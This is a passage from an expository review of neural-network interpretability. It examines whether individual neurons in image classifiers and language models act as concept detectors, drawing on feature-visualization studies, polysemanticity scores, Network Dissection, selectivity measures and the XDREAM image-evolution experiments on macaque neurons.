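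The choice of photographs also matters. The validation set contains 50 photographs of each class, so at least 950 of the 1,000 that activate an output neuron most must belong to other classes. The clusters for the "ostrich" neuron included lizards and leopards, but the search produced ostriches even when it started from averaged photographs of wild dogs, cows and giraffes. A cluster of lizards among the top 1,000 may therefore mean only that lizards activate the neuron more than most photographs do, perhaps because of something they share with ostriches. It does not establish that the neuron has a lizard facet.

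### The "scuba diver and turtle" neuron

The preferred image of one fc6 neuron looked like a cross between a scuba diver and a turtle. The 15 photographs that activated the neuron most included turtles and scuba divers, but also whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggested that "something underwater" might be the best name for the neuron. The wider set of 1,000 photographs was harder to explain because it also contained bells, human faces and trucks.

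The search produced much the same turtle with goggles even when it started from the mean image of photographs of human faces or cars. If the neuron had a separate facet for each of these, a search that started from faces should have ended with a face. Another fc6 neuron produced a yellow dog combined with a bathtub, and starting images as different as a white photocopier and a truck both led to the yellow dog. Some fc7 neurons also converged on one image, but a more coherent one, such as an arch or a bird resembling a quail. The researchers tried to keep the search close to its starting image by penalizing changes in the high-level code, but preliminary experiments showed no improvement.

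The adding neuron in the earlier example would produce convergence on a hybrid. Such convergence is evidence against separate, equally good peaks, at least under the image prior in these experiments. It does not show whether the neuron adds up several unrelated concepts or several signs of a single one.

To find out, Nguyen and colleagues turned to attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of a given photograph contributes to a neuron's activation. They used two:

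- Deconvolution sends the activation backwards through the network to produce a pattern of pixels. Its results were too noisy to identify the important regions.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the activation among the neurons of the layer below according to their contributions, and repeats this down to the pixels. It highlighted the outlines of divers, sharks and turtles, but also those of a metal bell, human heads and car wheels.

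The outlines suggested that the neuron might respond to a rounded shape vaguely like a pair of goggles. This was one of several explanations that Nguyen and colleagues left open:

| Explanation | What it accounts for | What remains to explain or test |
|---|---|---|
| The clusters were impure, and more clusters or a different objective would separate turtles, divers, whales and sharks | The mixture of objects | Why starting from faces or cars made no difference |
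| The neuron detects "something underwater" | The 15 strongest photographs | The bells, faces and trucks |
| The neuron detects a goggle-like outline | The highlighted bells, heads and wheels | Whether round outlines activate it without any underwater content |
| The neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of object | The variety of photographs | Whether the objects share a feature after all |
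| The neuron is one part of a distributed code | The variety of photographs and the lack of a clear name | What the other neurons in the pattern do |

Some of these explanations could be true together. For example, a neuron in a distributed code might also respond to round outlines. The difference between the top 15 and the top 1,000 photographs also matters, because the bells and trucks may have activated the neuron much less than the turtles did. Researchers could test the goggles explanation by showing the network round outlines on dry land and underwater scenes without round outlines. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that it was unclear what this neuron detects, and said the same of many others in fc6 and fc7.

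### Optimizing several images to be different

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, judged that starting from varied photographs had "limited success". Their alternative, which needs no photographs, optimizes several images for one neuron at the same time and rewards differences between them.

To compare images, the method first calculates a Gram matrix for each one from the activations in a layer:

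Gᵢⱼ = Σ (activation of filter i at a position) × (activation of filter j at the same position),

summed over all positions. The entry Gᵢⱼ is large when filters i and j are active in the same places. The diversity term for a set of images is then

C = −Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b),

summed over all pairs of different images a and b. The cosine is 1 when two matrices are proportional, so similar images lower C. The search maximizes C together with the neuron's activation.

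Suppose that a layer has two filters and two positions. In one image, filter 1 has activations (2, 0) and filter 2 has (0, 1), so the entries of the Gram matrix are 4, 0, 0 and 1. Swapping the two positions changes the image but not the matrix, so the cosine between the two images' matrices is 1 and the change earns no reward. If filter 1 instead has (1, 0) and filter 2 has (0, 2), the entries are 1, 0, 0 and 4, and the cosine falls to 8/17, or about 0.47. The term therefore rewards a different mix of textures but does not reward a rearrangement of the same ones.

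For one neuron in GoogLeNet, an ordinary preferred image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so Olah and colleagues changed their description to fur texture. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. For a neuron in a higher layer, the images showed several types of ball.

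The pressure to differ can also add things unrelated to the neuron, such as eyes, an example Olah and colleagues mention. The differences also may not follow natural categories. The images of balls did not cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls, though clusters of photographs might have. Photographs are therefore still needed to check whether each new image shows something that really activates the neuron.

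Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, used a similar idea to ask how much variety the earlier methods had missed. They begin with the brain's complex cells, which respond to stripes of one orientation and width wherever the light and dark bands fall. In a realistic model of such a cell, every placement of the bands produces more than 80% of the maximum response, but one works slightly better than the others. Ordinary activation maximization therefore repeatedly finds the same striped image, as it would for a simple cell, which tolerates no shift. In their example, four of six runs ended at that image.

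Their method maximizes the activations of a batch of images, plus a measure of how natural the images are, plus

λ · min d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where d is the distance between two images in the activations of the preceding layer. The minimum matters because rewarding the average distance could produce two groups of identical images, each far from the other group. Cadena and colleagues raised λ until any further increase would have pushed the average activation below 90% of the maximum. For the model of the complex cell, they used 80%, and the images then covered the possible placements evenly.

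They applied the method to VGG-19, a 19-layer classifier trained on ImageNet. For every neuron in a layer called conv3_1, the smallest distance between any two images in a batch grew by a factor of between 2 and 100, while activation fell by no more than 10%. Neurons in a copy of the network with random weights were much less invariant, so the effect depends on training. One conv3_1 neuron responded to a dark grid at any position and angle. Another responded only to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field, but the shape could vary in size and colour.

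These results weaken, but don't overturn, the finding that facets are absent from the lowest layers. A conv1 neuron in CaffeNet applies one set of weights to the pixels, so it has only one preferred pattern. Conv2 neurons may have invariances of this kind that the 2016 images didn't show. However, Cadena and colleagues did not test CaffeNet, and they found far less tolerance to shifts in ResNet-50 than in VGG-19.

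### Polysemantic neurons

The diversity term also revealed neurons that responded to seemingly unrelated things. The images for unit 55 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e showed cats, foxes and car bodies. Olah and colleagues took such examples as a sign that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls neurons that respond to multiple unrelated inputs polysemantic, and describes them as a major challenge. It also reports that many neurons look mysterious at first but turn out to have a simple explanation, so calling a neuron polysemantic partly reflects how far people have searched for one. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, where "as far as anyone can tell" no feature common to cats and cars explains the response.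 One proposed reason for this mixing is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

### Counting a neuron's meanings

A reliable count of unrelated triggers would show how often a single name is wrong. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, proposed a score for neurons in image classifiers. For each neuron, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most, turned them into lists of 512 numbers with CLIP, and divided them into two to five clusters. The score multiplies three quantities:

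- how well the clusters separate;
- how closely they match the class labels of the images;
- how much better the best text description of each cluster fits than the second best.

The first quantity uses the silhouette coefficient, (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is a patch's average distance to the other patches in its cluster and b is its average distance to the patches in the nearest other cluster. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the coefficient is 0.6. Before multiplying the quantities, Gupta and Kumar compare each one with its value in randomized data and convert it to a scale on which 0.5 means no better than chance.

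In ResNet-50, most high-scoring neurons had two or three clusters. The top patches of one neuron split almost evenly between column-like structures and foliage. Scores were higher in the last block of layers than in the one before. The full score separated real neurons in the last block from randomized data at 0.987, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Several problems make the counts hard to trust. The search begins at two clusters, so it can never find that a neuron has one meaning. The randomization for the first quantity rotates all the patches' codes together, and a rotation R preserves every distance:

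‖Rzᵢ − Rzⱼ‖ = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖.

Rotated data should therefore cluster as well as the original data, so the comparison cannot show that the clusters are better than chance. The reported perfect separation on this quantity alone is hard to reconcile with the procedure. The third quantity compares two descriptions of the same cluster, not descriptions of different clusters, so two clusters of dog faces could both score well as "dog face".

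The rankings were also unstable. Rankings based on 40 patches per neuron had a correlation of 0.42 with those based on 50, and replacing the text model gave a correlation of 0.21 for the third quantity. Gupta and Kumar also swapped patches in images for ten high-scoring neurons. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, but one from the neuron's other cluster lowered it significantly. They read this as evidence that the clusters are real, but the result is also puzzling, because a neuron with two strong triggers should respond well to either.

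A neuron's concepts are no easier to count in language models. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the texts that activated a neuron most, split the description into separate conditions and grouped these by meaning. The average number of groups per neuron was 4.5 to 5.5 across the four layers they studied in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They deliberately kept every plausible cue in the first description, which may inflate the count. A later stage rewrites each explanation to better predict the neuron's activations. This improved the predictions in every layer, but it doesn't confirm the number of groups, because the stage works within the existing groups and never merges them.

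A more basic objection concerns what counts as unrelated. If a neuron in a language model is active for "bank" in sentences about lenders and about rivers, it may combine two concepts, or it may simply respond to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated these possibilities by comparing neuron activity for four kinds of word pair, which "bank" can illustrate:

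| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) in two sentences | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| **Different word** | "bank" (riverside) and "shore" | "bank" (lender) and "violin" |

The study covered 407 words in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, two uses of one word with different meanings produced more similar activity than two words with the same meaning. The size of this effect was measured as the difference between these two similarities, divided by the difference between the similarity for one word used twice with the same meaning and the similarity for two words with different meanings. In GPT-2, this ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so word form mattered less in later layers. In LLaMA-2-70B, the ratio was 0.45, with similarities of 0.117 for one word with different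 meanings and 0.076 for two words with the same meaning.

How much apparent polysemanticity this explains depends on whether one counts pairs of inputs or neurons. Among neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form. That figure applies only to inputs containing words with several meanings, not to ordinary text. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the scores for GPT-2, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons lost the label. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 neurons most closely tied to each word. They do not deny that superposition exists.

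A shared word form plays the same role in this argument as the goggle-like outline does for the fc6 neuron. If that neuron responds to the outline, a method that groups photographs by object will treat turtles, divers and bells as separate meanings. The same four-way comparison would work for images, using pairs of photographs that share only an outline or only an object.

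## What a neuron must do to count as a concept detector

A neuron with only one meaning can still be a poor detector. Suppose a neuron responds to spouts and nothing else. Its preferred image may well show a teapot, but the neuron will also be active for watering cans, and inactive for a teapot whose spout points away from the camera. To detect teapots, a neuron has to respond strongly to teapots, respond to nothing else, and respond to all teapots. A preferred input is evidence only of the strong response. Testing the other two properties requires inputs that weren't chosen for activating the neuron.

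### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose 50 photographs in a set of 50,000 show a candle, and a neuron is active for 40 of these and 400 of the others.

| | Candle | No candle |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 40 hits | 400 false alarms |
| Neuron inactive | 10 misses | 49,550 correct rejections |

Suppose a neuron activates for 40 of the 50 photographs that show a candle and 400 of the 49,950 that don't. Its recall is the share of candle photographs that activate it, 40/50 = 80%. Its precision is the share of activating photographs that show a candle, 40/440 = 9%. Its false-alarm rate is the share of photographs without candles that activate it, 400/49,950 = 0.8%.

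Someone who took each activation of this neuron as a sign of a candle would be wrong ten times out of eleven. Yet its synthesized image and the nine photographs that activate it most may all show candles, so someone who saw only these images would call it a candle detector.

Precision depends on the test set as well as the neuron. If half of the 50,000 photographs showed candles, the same neuron would produce 20,000 hits and about 200 false alarms, for a precision of 99%. Its recall and false-alarm rate would not change. All three numbers also depend on how high an activation has to be to count as "active". Raising this threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall or leaves it the same, so a pair of precision and recall figures describes a neuron at only one threshold.

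### Preferred and selective stimuli

Activation maximization raises the activation of one neuron without regard to the others in its layer. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues point out that the resulting image may activate another neuron even more. For example, an image made for the "hartebeest" neuron may more strongly activate the neuron for "impala", a similar antelope. Because such an image may not show what is unique to the chosen neuron, they recommend looking for a selective stimulus, an image that activates the chosen neuron more than any other neuron in the layer.

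One way to find such an image is to maximize the logarithm of the neuron's softmax value:

log pᵢ = aᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

Its gradient is

∂log pᵢ/∂x = ∂aᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ · ∂aⱼ/∂x.

Plug and Play Generative Networks maximizes the logarithm of pᵢ. Each step raises the chosen neuron's activation and lowers those of the layer's other neurons, especially the most active ones. Earlier researchers had tried maximizing pᵢ itself and found that the images were worse than those from maximizing plain activations. The gradient of pᵢ is the gradient of log pᵢ multiplied by pᵢ, so when pᵢ is one in a thousand, the steps are a thousand times smaller. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this numerical difficulty, and not the inclusion of the other neurons, may explain the poor results.

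A selective stimulus can look quite different from a preferred one. Let s measure how much of an antelope's body an image shows, and d how much it shows of some trait that hartebeests have and impalas lack. Suppose that the two neurons compute

a(hartebeest) = 3s + d and a(impala) = 3s − d,

and fix the length of (s, d) at 1. The hartebeest neuron's preferred input is about (0.95, 0.32), which is mostly body. It produces an activation of 3.16 in the hartebeest neuron and 2.53 in the impala neuron. With only these two neurons in the layer, the softmax depends on the difference between them, 2d, so the most selective input is (0, 1). This shows the distinguishing trait and no antelope. It activates the hartebeest neuron less than a third as strongly, at 1, but brings the impala neuron down to −1.

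Nguyen and colleagues had tried this in 2016 for similar classes such as Indian and African elephants. The images for the two classes became distinct, but the researchers wrote that interpreting the patterns needed further work.

A neuron's selectivity depends on how it responds to many images. A selective stimulus shows only that one image activates the neuron more than it activates neighbouring neurons, so it is not evidence that the neuron is selective. Even if an image activated the candle neuron and no other, that neuron would still be active for the 400 photographs without candles.

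### Hidden neurons that respond to unlabeled concepts

Output neurons do much better on these measures. Gale and colleagues examined one in AlexNet and found that the 100 photographs that activated it most all belonged to its class. But an output neuron is trained to respond to its class, so its selectivity is not evidence that hidden neurons become detectors without being trained to detect a particular concept. A hidden neuron that detects something nobody labeled would be better evidence.

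In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues built a program that displays every neuron's activation while a person moves objects in front of a webcam. They concluded that the representations on some layers were "surprisingly local". In conv4 and conv5 they found what they described as detectors for text, flowers, fruit and faces. ImageNet has no class for text or faces, so they suggested that the network had learned these concepts because they help it recognize other things. The face neuron conv5_151 kept responding when the size, pose, lighting and surroundings of a face changed.

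This is some evidence of good recall for faces, since the researchers varied the input instead of looking only at the strongest responses. But they did not count false alarms, and a person with a webcam can show a network only a few of the things that might cause them. Flowers were found to activate the "dog face" neuron because someone happened to have a flowered blanket. Yosinski and colleagues also limited their claim, writing that later convolutional layers were "somewhat local" and that not all of the neurons matched natural parts of objects.

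In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) examined hidden neurons more systematically by comparing the places network from the earlier comparison with DGN-AM to a network of the same architecture trained on ImageNet's objects. The places network was trained on 2.4 million photographs whose labels named scenes, such as bedrooms and art galleries, but never objects, such as beds or paintings. Online workers named each neuron after viewing the important regions of the 60 photographs that activated it most. They then marked the images that did not fit the name and assigned the name to one of six levels, from simple elements and colours to objects and whole scenes.

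The researchers also mixed in three images that did not belong, and accepted a worker's answer only if the worker rejected all three. They defined a neuron's precision as the share of images that fit its name, and analysed the neurons that scored above 75%, which made up about 60% of each layer.

By this standard, 141 of the 256 neurons in the places network's layer pool5, which holds the pooled output of conv5, detected objects, including 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps. The ImageNet network had fewer object detectors and more detectors for parts of objects, though 15 of its neurons responded to dogs. Zhou and colleagues also asked why the places network had learned these objects and not others. The number of neurons for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a set of annotated scenes, and at 0.84 with the number of place categories for which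 it was the most informative object. Training on places therefore seems to produce neurons for the objects that help to tell places apart.

These results are good evidence that hidden neurons can learn to respond strongly to objects without being given labels for them. But the precision score covers only the top 60 photographs. A neuron could score 100% and still be moderately active for thousands of photographs of other things, or miss most examples of its object. Misses are likely, since Zhou and colleagues found that each lamp neuron responded to a particular type of lamp. Each of these neurons would have low recall for "lamp" and perhaps high recall for a narrower description.

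The agreement between DGN-AM's images and the names from this study has the same limit. Both methods examine what activates a neuron most, so their agreement can support claims about its strongest triggers, but neither method tests whether the neuron also activates when the concept is absent.

### Matching neurons to labeled pixels

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a set of annotated images called Broden, instead of people, to assign concepts to neurons. Broden combines several existing datasets and covers 468 kinds of scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. For most of these, the annotations mark which pixels show the concept. A pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

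Their method works for any convolutional neuron and needs no further training:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the neuron's activation at each position.
2. Set a threshold that only 0.5% of these activations, over all positions and images, exceed.
3. Enlarge the neuron's map of activations to the size of the annotations, and mark the area above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked area with the annotations for each concept.
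5. Give the neuron the label of the best-matching concept if the match is good enough.

The measure of the match is intersection over union:

IoU = (area where the neuron is active and the concept is present) / (area where at least one of these is true)

Bau and colleagues sum each area over all images in the dataset that have annotations of the relevant kind, then divide. They call a neuron a detector if the ratio exceeds 0.04.

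Unlike the precision score for 60 photographs, this measure penalizes both false alarms and misses. It can be written in terms of precision and recall, calculated over areas:

1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

If precision and recall are equal, an IoU of 0.04 requires each to be only 7.7%. Suppose the dataset has 1,000,000 positions, the neuron is active at 5,000 of them, and the concept covers another 5,000. The neuron gets the label if 385 positions are in both groups, and the other 4,615 positions where it is active can show anything else. An overlap of 385 is still far more than the 25 or so positions expected by chance. The candle neuron would pass easily if IoU were calculated over whole photographs instead of positions, with a score of 40/450 = 0.09.

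The fixed activity threshold also limits the scores of common concepts. A neuron active at 0.5% of positions can cover at most a tenth of a concept that fills 5% of them, so its IoU cannot exceed about 0.1 even if it is active only where the concept is present.

Bau and colleagues used the threshold of 0.04 to compare networks, not to establish how many true detectors each one has. They report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked. ResNet detected the largest number of distinct concepts in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on images of places detected more concepts than those trained on ImageNet. Training without human labels produced many texture detectors but few object detectors, and a network that had learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors. In a version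 of AlexNet without its fully connected layers, tripling the width of conv5 to 768 neurons produced many more detectors, but widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 added few new concepts.

To check the labels, the researchers showed people 15 images for each neuron of a places network, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of those regions. The comparison covered only neurons for which raters had accepted the earlier human description.

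| Layer | Neurons with an accepted human description | Human descriptions accepted by a second group | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The method can assign only labels from its list of concepts, which may explain the poor labels in conv1, where the list had few suitable entries. Some disagreements were about how to describe the same pattern, as when the method labeled a neuron "crosswalk" and a person had described it as "horizontal lines". Since people saw only the strongest responses, their approval does not confirm that a neuron is inactive for everything else.

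The single label can also hide a second concept. A neuron can pass the threshold for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues keep only the best match. They show one GoogLeNet neuron that was active for both horses and dogs, and another for both white ellipsoids and jets. "Horse or dog" could describe the first neuron better than either word alone, but Broden has no such entry.

### Gale and colleagues: different scores for the same neurons

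Gale and colleagues tested whether neurons that earlier studies had called detectors also did well on stricter measures. Anh Nguyen, first author on the DGN-AM paper, took part in the study, as did Jeffrey Bowers, who had found perfectly selective units in networks for short-term memory.

They ran all 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then randomly chose 233 neurons from conv5, 2,738 from fc6 and 2,239 from fc7, and calculated several scores for each one:

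- **Localist selectivity**: whether every photograph of one class activates the neuron more than every photograph of any other class. A neuron that passes is a grandmother cell in their sense.
- **Precision**: the largest share of the 60 most activating photographs that belong to a single class. This approximates the measure that Zhou and colleagues used, with ImageNet's labels in place of people's names.
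- **Class selectivity**: (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the mean activation for photographs of the class and μ₂ the mean for all others. Ari Morcos and co-workers introduced this measure in 2018.
- **Recall at perfect precision**: the share of a class that activates the neuron more than any photograph from outside the class does. A more lenient version requires a precision of only 95%.
- **Maximum informedness**: the highest value of recall minus the false-alarm rate that the neuron reaches for any class at any threshold. It is 1 for a perfect detector, and the candle neuron scores 0.80 − 0.008 = 0.79.

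No neuron passed the localist test. In fc7, 14 neurons had a precision above 90% and 1,487 had a class selectivity above 0.9, so the layer could appear to contain 14 detectors or 1,487, depending on the measure. The highest recall at perfect precision in any of the three layers was 8%, for an fc7 neuron with a precision of 97% and a class selectivity of 0.9 for monarch butterflies. At least one photograph of something else activated this neuron more strongly than 92% of the monarch photographs did.

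Another monarch neuron, fc6.1199, shows how far the scores can differ.

| Measure for neuron fc6.1199 and monarch butterflies | Result |
|---|---|
| Monarchs among the 60 most activating photographs | 59 (98%) |
| Class selectivity | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Share of all 1,241 monarchs that are among those 60 photographs | 5% |
| Monarchs that do not activate the neuron at all | 72 (6%) |

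Gale and colleagues cite the 5% as a sign of poor sensitivity, but a perfect detector would also score 5%, because 60 photographs cannot include more than 60 of the 1,241 monarchs. The figure is a better argument against the precision measure, which covers only a neuron's response to a small part of a class. The 72 monarchs that produced no activation are misses at any threshold, and the others produced activations across the neuron's whole range.

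### Problems with class selectivity

Class selectivity gives misleading results because it compares averages. Many neurons in fc6 and fc7 are inactive for most photographs, so μ₂ is close to zero and even a modest average for one class gives a high score. Gale and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which a neuron is active for only one photograph of a class and nothing else. It scores 1, the same as a perfect detector. In another constructed case, every photograph of one class activates the neuron slightly more than any other photograph does. This neuron separates the class perfectly but scores only 0.06.

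AlexNet also has neurons that score high on class selectivity without being devoted to one class. Neuron fc7.31 had the highest class selectivity of any hidden neuron, 0.94, but its precision was 11% on the 100 photographs that activated it most. Neurons in fc7 averaged 0.848 for their best class and 0.831 for their second best, although a neuron devoted to one class should score much lower for its second. One neuron scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among the photographs that activated it most was "orangutan".

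The other measures do not agree well either. Across neurons, precision correlated at 0.38 with class selectivity and only 0.15 with maximum informedness. A neuron's rank therefore depends heavily on which measure a researcher picks.

### False alarms for rare classes

The best neuron by maximum informedness scored 0.91, again for monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the photographs above its threshold were not monarchs, and that the corresponding share was at least 96% for every neuron. They call this share the false-alarm rate, but it is the complement of precision. The false-alarm rate is normally the share of non-monarchs that activate the neuron. The 99% also seems slightly too high. With a score of 0.91, at most 9% of the other 720,295 photographs, or about 65,000, can be above the threshold, and only if all 1,241 monarchs are above it too. Non-monarchs would then make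 up about 98% of the photographs above the threshold.

Much of this large share is due to the rarity of monarchs, which make up only 0.17% of the photographs. A neuron that was active for 95% of monarchs and 1% of everything else would have a higher informedness than any that Gale and colleagues found, but 86% of the photographs that activated it would still be false alarms. Choosing a threshold to maximise informedness also tends to produce a low one, because admitting another 1% of the non-monarchs lowers informedness no more than missing another 1% of the monarchs, although the first is 7,203 photographs and the second only 12.

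Recall at perfect precision has the opposite bias. One unusual photograph can ruin the score, and so can one labeled "daisy" that has a monarch on the flower. The lenient version, which allows 5% of the photographs above the threshold to come from other classes, reduces this problem, and Gale and colleagues report a similar pattern of low scores with it. The two kinds of measure describe each neuron at a very low and a very high threshold, but not how well it would do at a threshold in between.

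### People's ratings of the synthesized images

Gale and colleagues also tested whether people saw objects in the neurons' preferred images. They used Plug and Play Generative Networks to make 100 images for each of 3,299 neurons in AlexNet, and showed each set as a grid to five or six people. Participants said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it. They were told to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. The last two columns of the table cover only neurons for which at least 80% of the answers were "yes".

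| Layer | "Yes" answers | Neurons with at least 80% "yes" | Agreement among people on the name | Name matches the class of the most activating photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 89.5% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 80.4% | 23.3% |
| fc8 (output) | 71.2% | 59.3% | 96.5% | 95.4% |

When people consistently named an object in an output neuron's images, the name was almost always right. People rarely saw a consistent object in hidden neurons' images, and when they did, its name usually did not match the photograph that most activated the neuron. The recognizable images that Nguyen and colleagues published for output neurons are therefore a poor guide to what the method produces for hidden neurons.

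The low match rates are less certain. In conv5, the rate of 34.1% is based on only 11 neurons (4.3% of 256), so it has a standard error of 14 percentage points. A mismatch may also mean that the neuron responds to something that has no ImageNet class.

The 4.3% is hard to compare directly with the 71% of conv5 labels that people accepted in the test of Network Dissection, because the two studies tested different things. Bau and colleagues allowed textures, colours and parts, highlighted regions of real photographs, and tested a network trained on places. Gale and colleagues asked only about objects, animals and places, used synthesized images, and tested a network trained on objects. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

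### Are the "bus detectors" selective for buses?

Gale and colleagues tested Network Dissection more directly by examining neurons it had labeled "bus". The labels came from a later paper on the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), which concludes that single neurons are more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary set of directions. ImageNet has three classes of bus (school bus, trolleybus and minibus), so its labels provide a separate test. The researchers used the first 100 photographs of each ImageNet class, for a total of 100,000 photographs, 300 of them of buses.

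| Network and training images | Neurons labeled "bus" | Highest IoU for "bus" | Buses among the 100 photographs that most activate that neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 25 | 0.11 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, places | 17 | 0.17 | 27 |
| VGG-16, places | 7 | 0.15 (two neurons) | 45 and 53 |

None of the 49 neurons had more than 58 buses in its top 100, so none would meet the 75% standard that Zhou and colleagues set. The neuron with 58 had an IoU of only 0.08, lower than that of the neuron with no buses in its top 100.

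The labels still carry some information, though. Every one of these neurons was more active on average for buses than for other photographs. Fewer than one in 100 randomly chosen photographs would show a bus, so 27 or 53 in the top 100 is far more than expected by chance. Even the GoogLeNet neuron with no buses in its top 100 had a mean activation of 72.5 for buses and 22.8 for everything else. It may respond to a feature that buses share with other things, such as a row of windows, and some of those things may activate it more. Broden and ImageNet also contain different mixes of photographs, so a feature that mostly indicates buses in one set may mostly indicate something else in the other.

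### How much depends on the word "detector"

Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a neuron must be to count as a detector is a matter of terminology. A strict standard could require it to separate a class perfectly. They also consider a more moderate standard, under which a neuron must have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at some threshold, so that its recall and precision are both above 50%. The candle neuron fails because it has 400 false alarms for 40 hits. The scores they report for very low and very high thresholds don't settle whether any hidden neuron in AlexNet meets this standard, and the result would depend on how many photographs of other things the test included.

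The researchers mostly agree about what they measured. A neuron can have 59 monarchs among its top 60 photographs, which would meet Zhou and colleagues' requirement for a detector, and still fail to respond to 72 other monarchs. But the choice of word affects what people expect. Someone who hears that a neuron has "learned to detect" monarchs will expect it to be inactive when there are none, which would usually be wrong for the hidden neurons in this study.

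One disagreement is about evidence rather than definitions. Gale and colleagues measured selectivity in AlexNet only for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A perfect face detector would do badly on all their measures, because faces appear in photographs of many classes, from "bow tie" to "scuba diver". Their results are strong evidence that AlexNet's hidden neurons are not detectors for the classes it learns to name, but much weaker evidence about concepts such as text and faces, which Yosinski and colleagues considered the clearest cases. Testing those would require photographs labeled for text and faces, and a count of false alarms. Network Dissection has labels for objects, parts and textures, but its threshold is too low to establish that a neuron is a reliable detector. All of these networks use designs from 2012 to 2015, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

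A network can classify images well without reliable detectors in its hidden layers. In the first example, candles appear in one photograph in 1,000, but in one of every 11 photographs that activate the neuron. Suppose a second neuron has the same recall and false-alarm rate and makes its errors independently of the first. Both neurons will be active for about 32 of the 50 photographs with candles and about three of the other 49,950, so their joint activity detects candles with 91% precision, compared with 9% for either neuron alone. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that concepts in modern networks "can be highly distributed" and proposed applying activation maximization to groups of neurons.

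## The same generator applied to neurons in the monkey brain

The "face cells" of the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system, are among the best-known neurons named after their preferred stimuli. They fire more for pictures of faces than for pictures of other objects. Experimenters found them using hand-picked pictures, so they knew only that faces made the cells fire more than the other things they had tried. They could test only a tiny fraction of possible images, since there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ even with just 100 × 100 black or white pixels.

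In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) instead used the firing of neurons in living macaques to determine the images. Their method, XDREAM, uses the same kind of generator as DGN-AM, with codes of 4,096 numbers.

### Evolution in place of gradients

To calculate its gradients, DGN-AM needs every weight between the image and the neuron, and nobody knows these for a brain. Measuring the gradient would take too long. Showing a picture took about a quarter of a second, so changing the 4,096 values one at a time would take 17 minutes for a single step, and a neuron's response to one showing is noisy. Ponce and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which needs only a score for each image. One cycle, or generation, works as follows:

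1. The generator turns 40 codes into 40 pictures. In the first generation, these are random grey textures.
2. The monkey looks at a fixed point, for drops of water or juice, while each picture appears for 100 milliseconds.
3. An electrode records the neuron's firing rate between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the picture appears. Subtracting the background rate gives the picture's score.
4. The ten codes with the highest scores pass unchanged into the next generation. Their pictures appear again, so a code that scored well by luck gets another measurement.
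5. The algorithm creates 30 new codes. Each combines two parents, with one contributing 75% and the other 25%, and each value then has a one-in-four chance of a random change.

The probability that code i becomes a parent is

pᵢ = exp(0.5 zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(0.5 zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the generation's average. A code two standard deviations above average is about 2.7 times as likely to be a parent as an average one. Weaker codes still contribute, which keeps some variety in the population.

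A session lasted one to three hours and ran for up to 250 generations. The researchers mixed photographs and line drawings in with the synthetic pictures so they could tell whether the neuron had become more or less active overall.

### What the evolved images looked like

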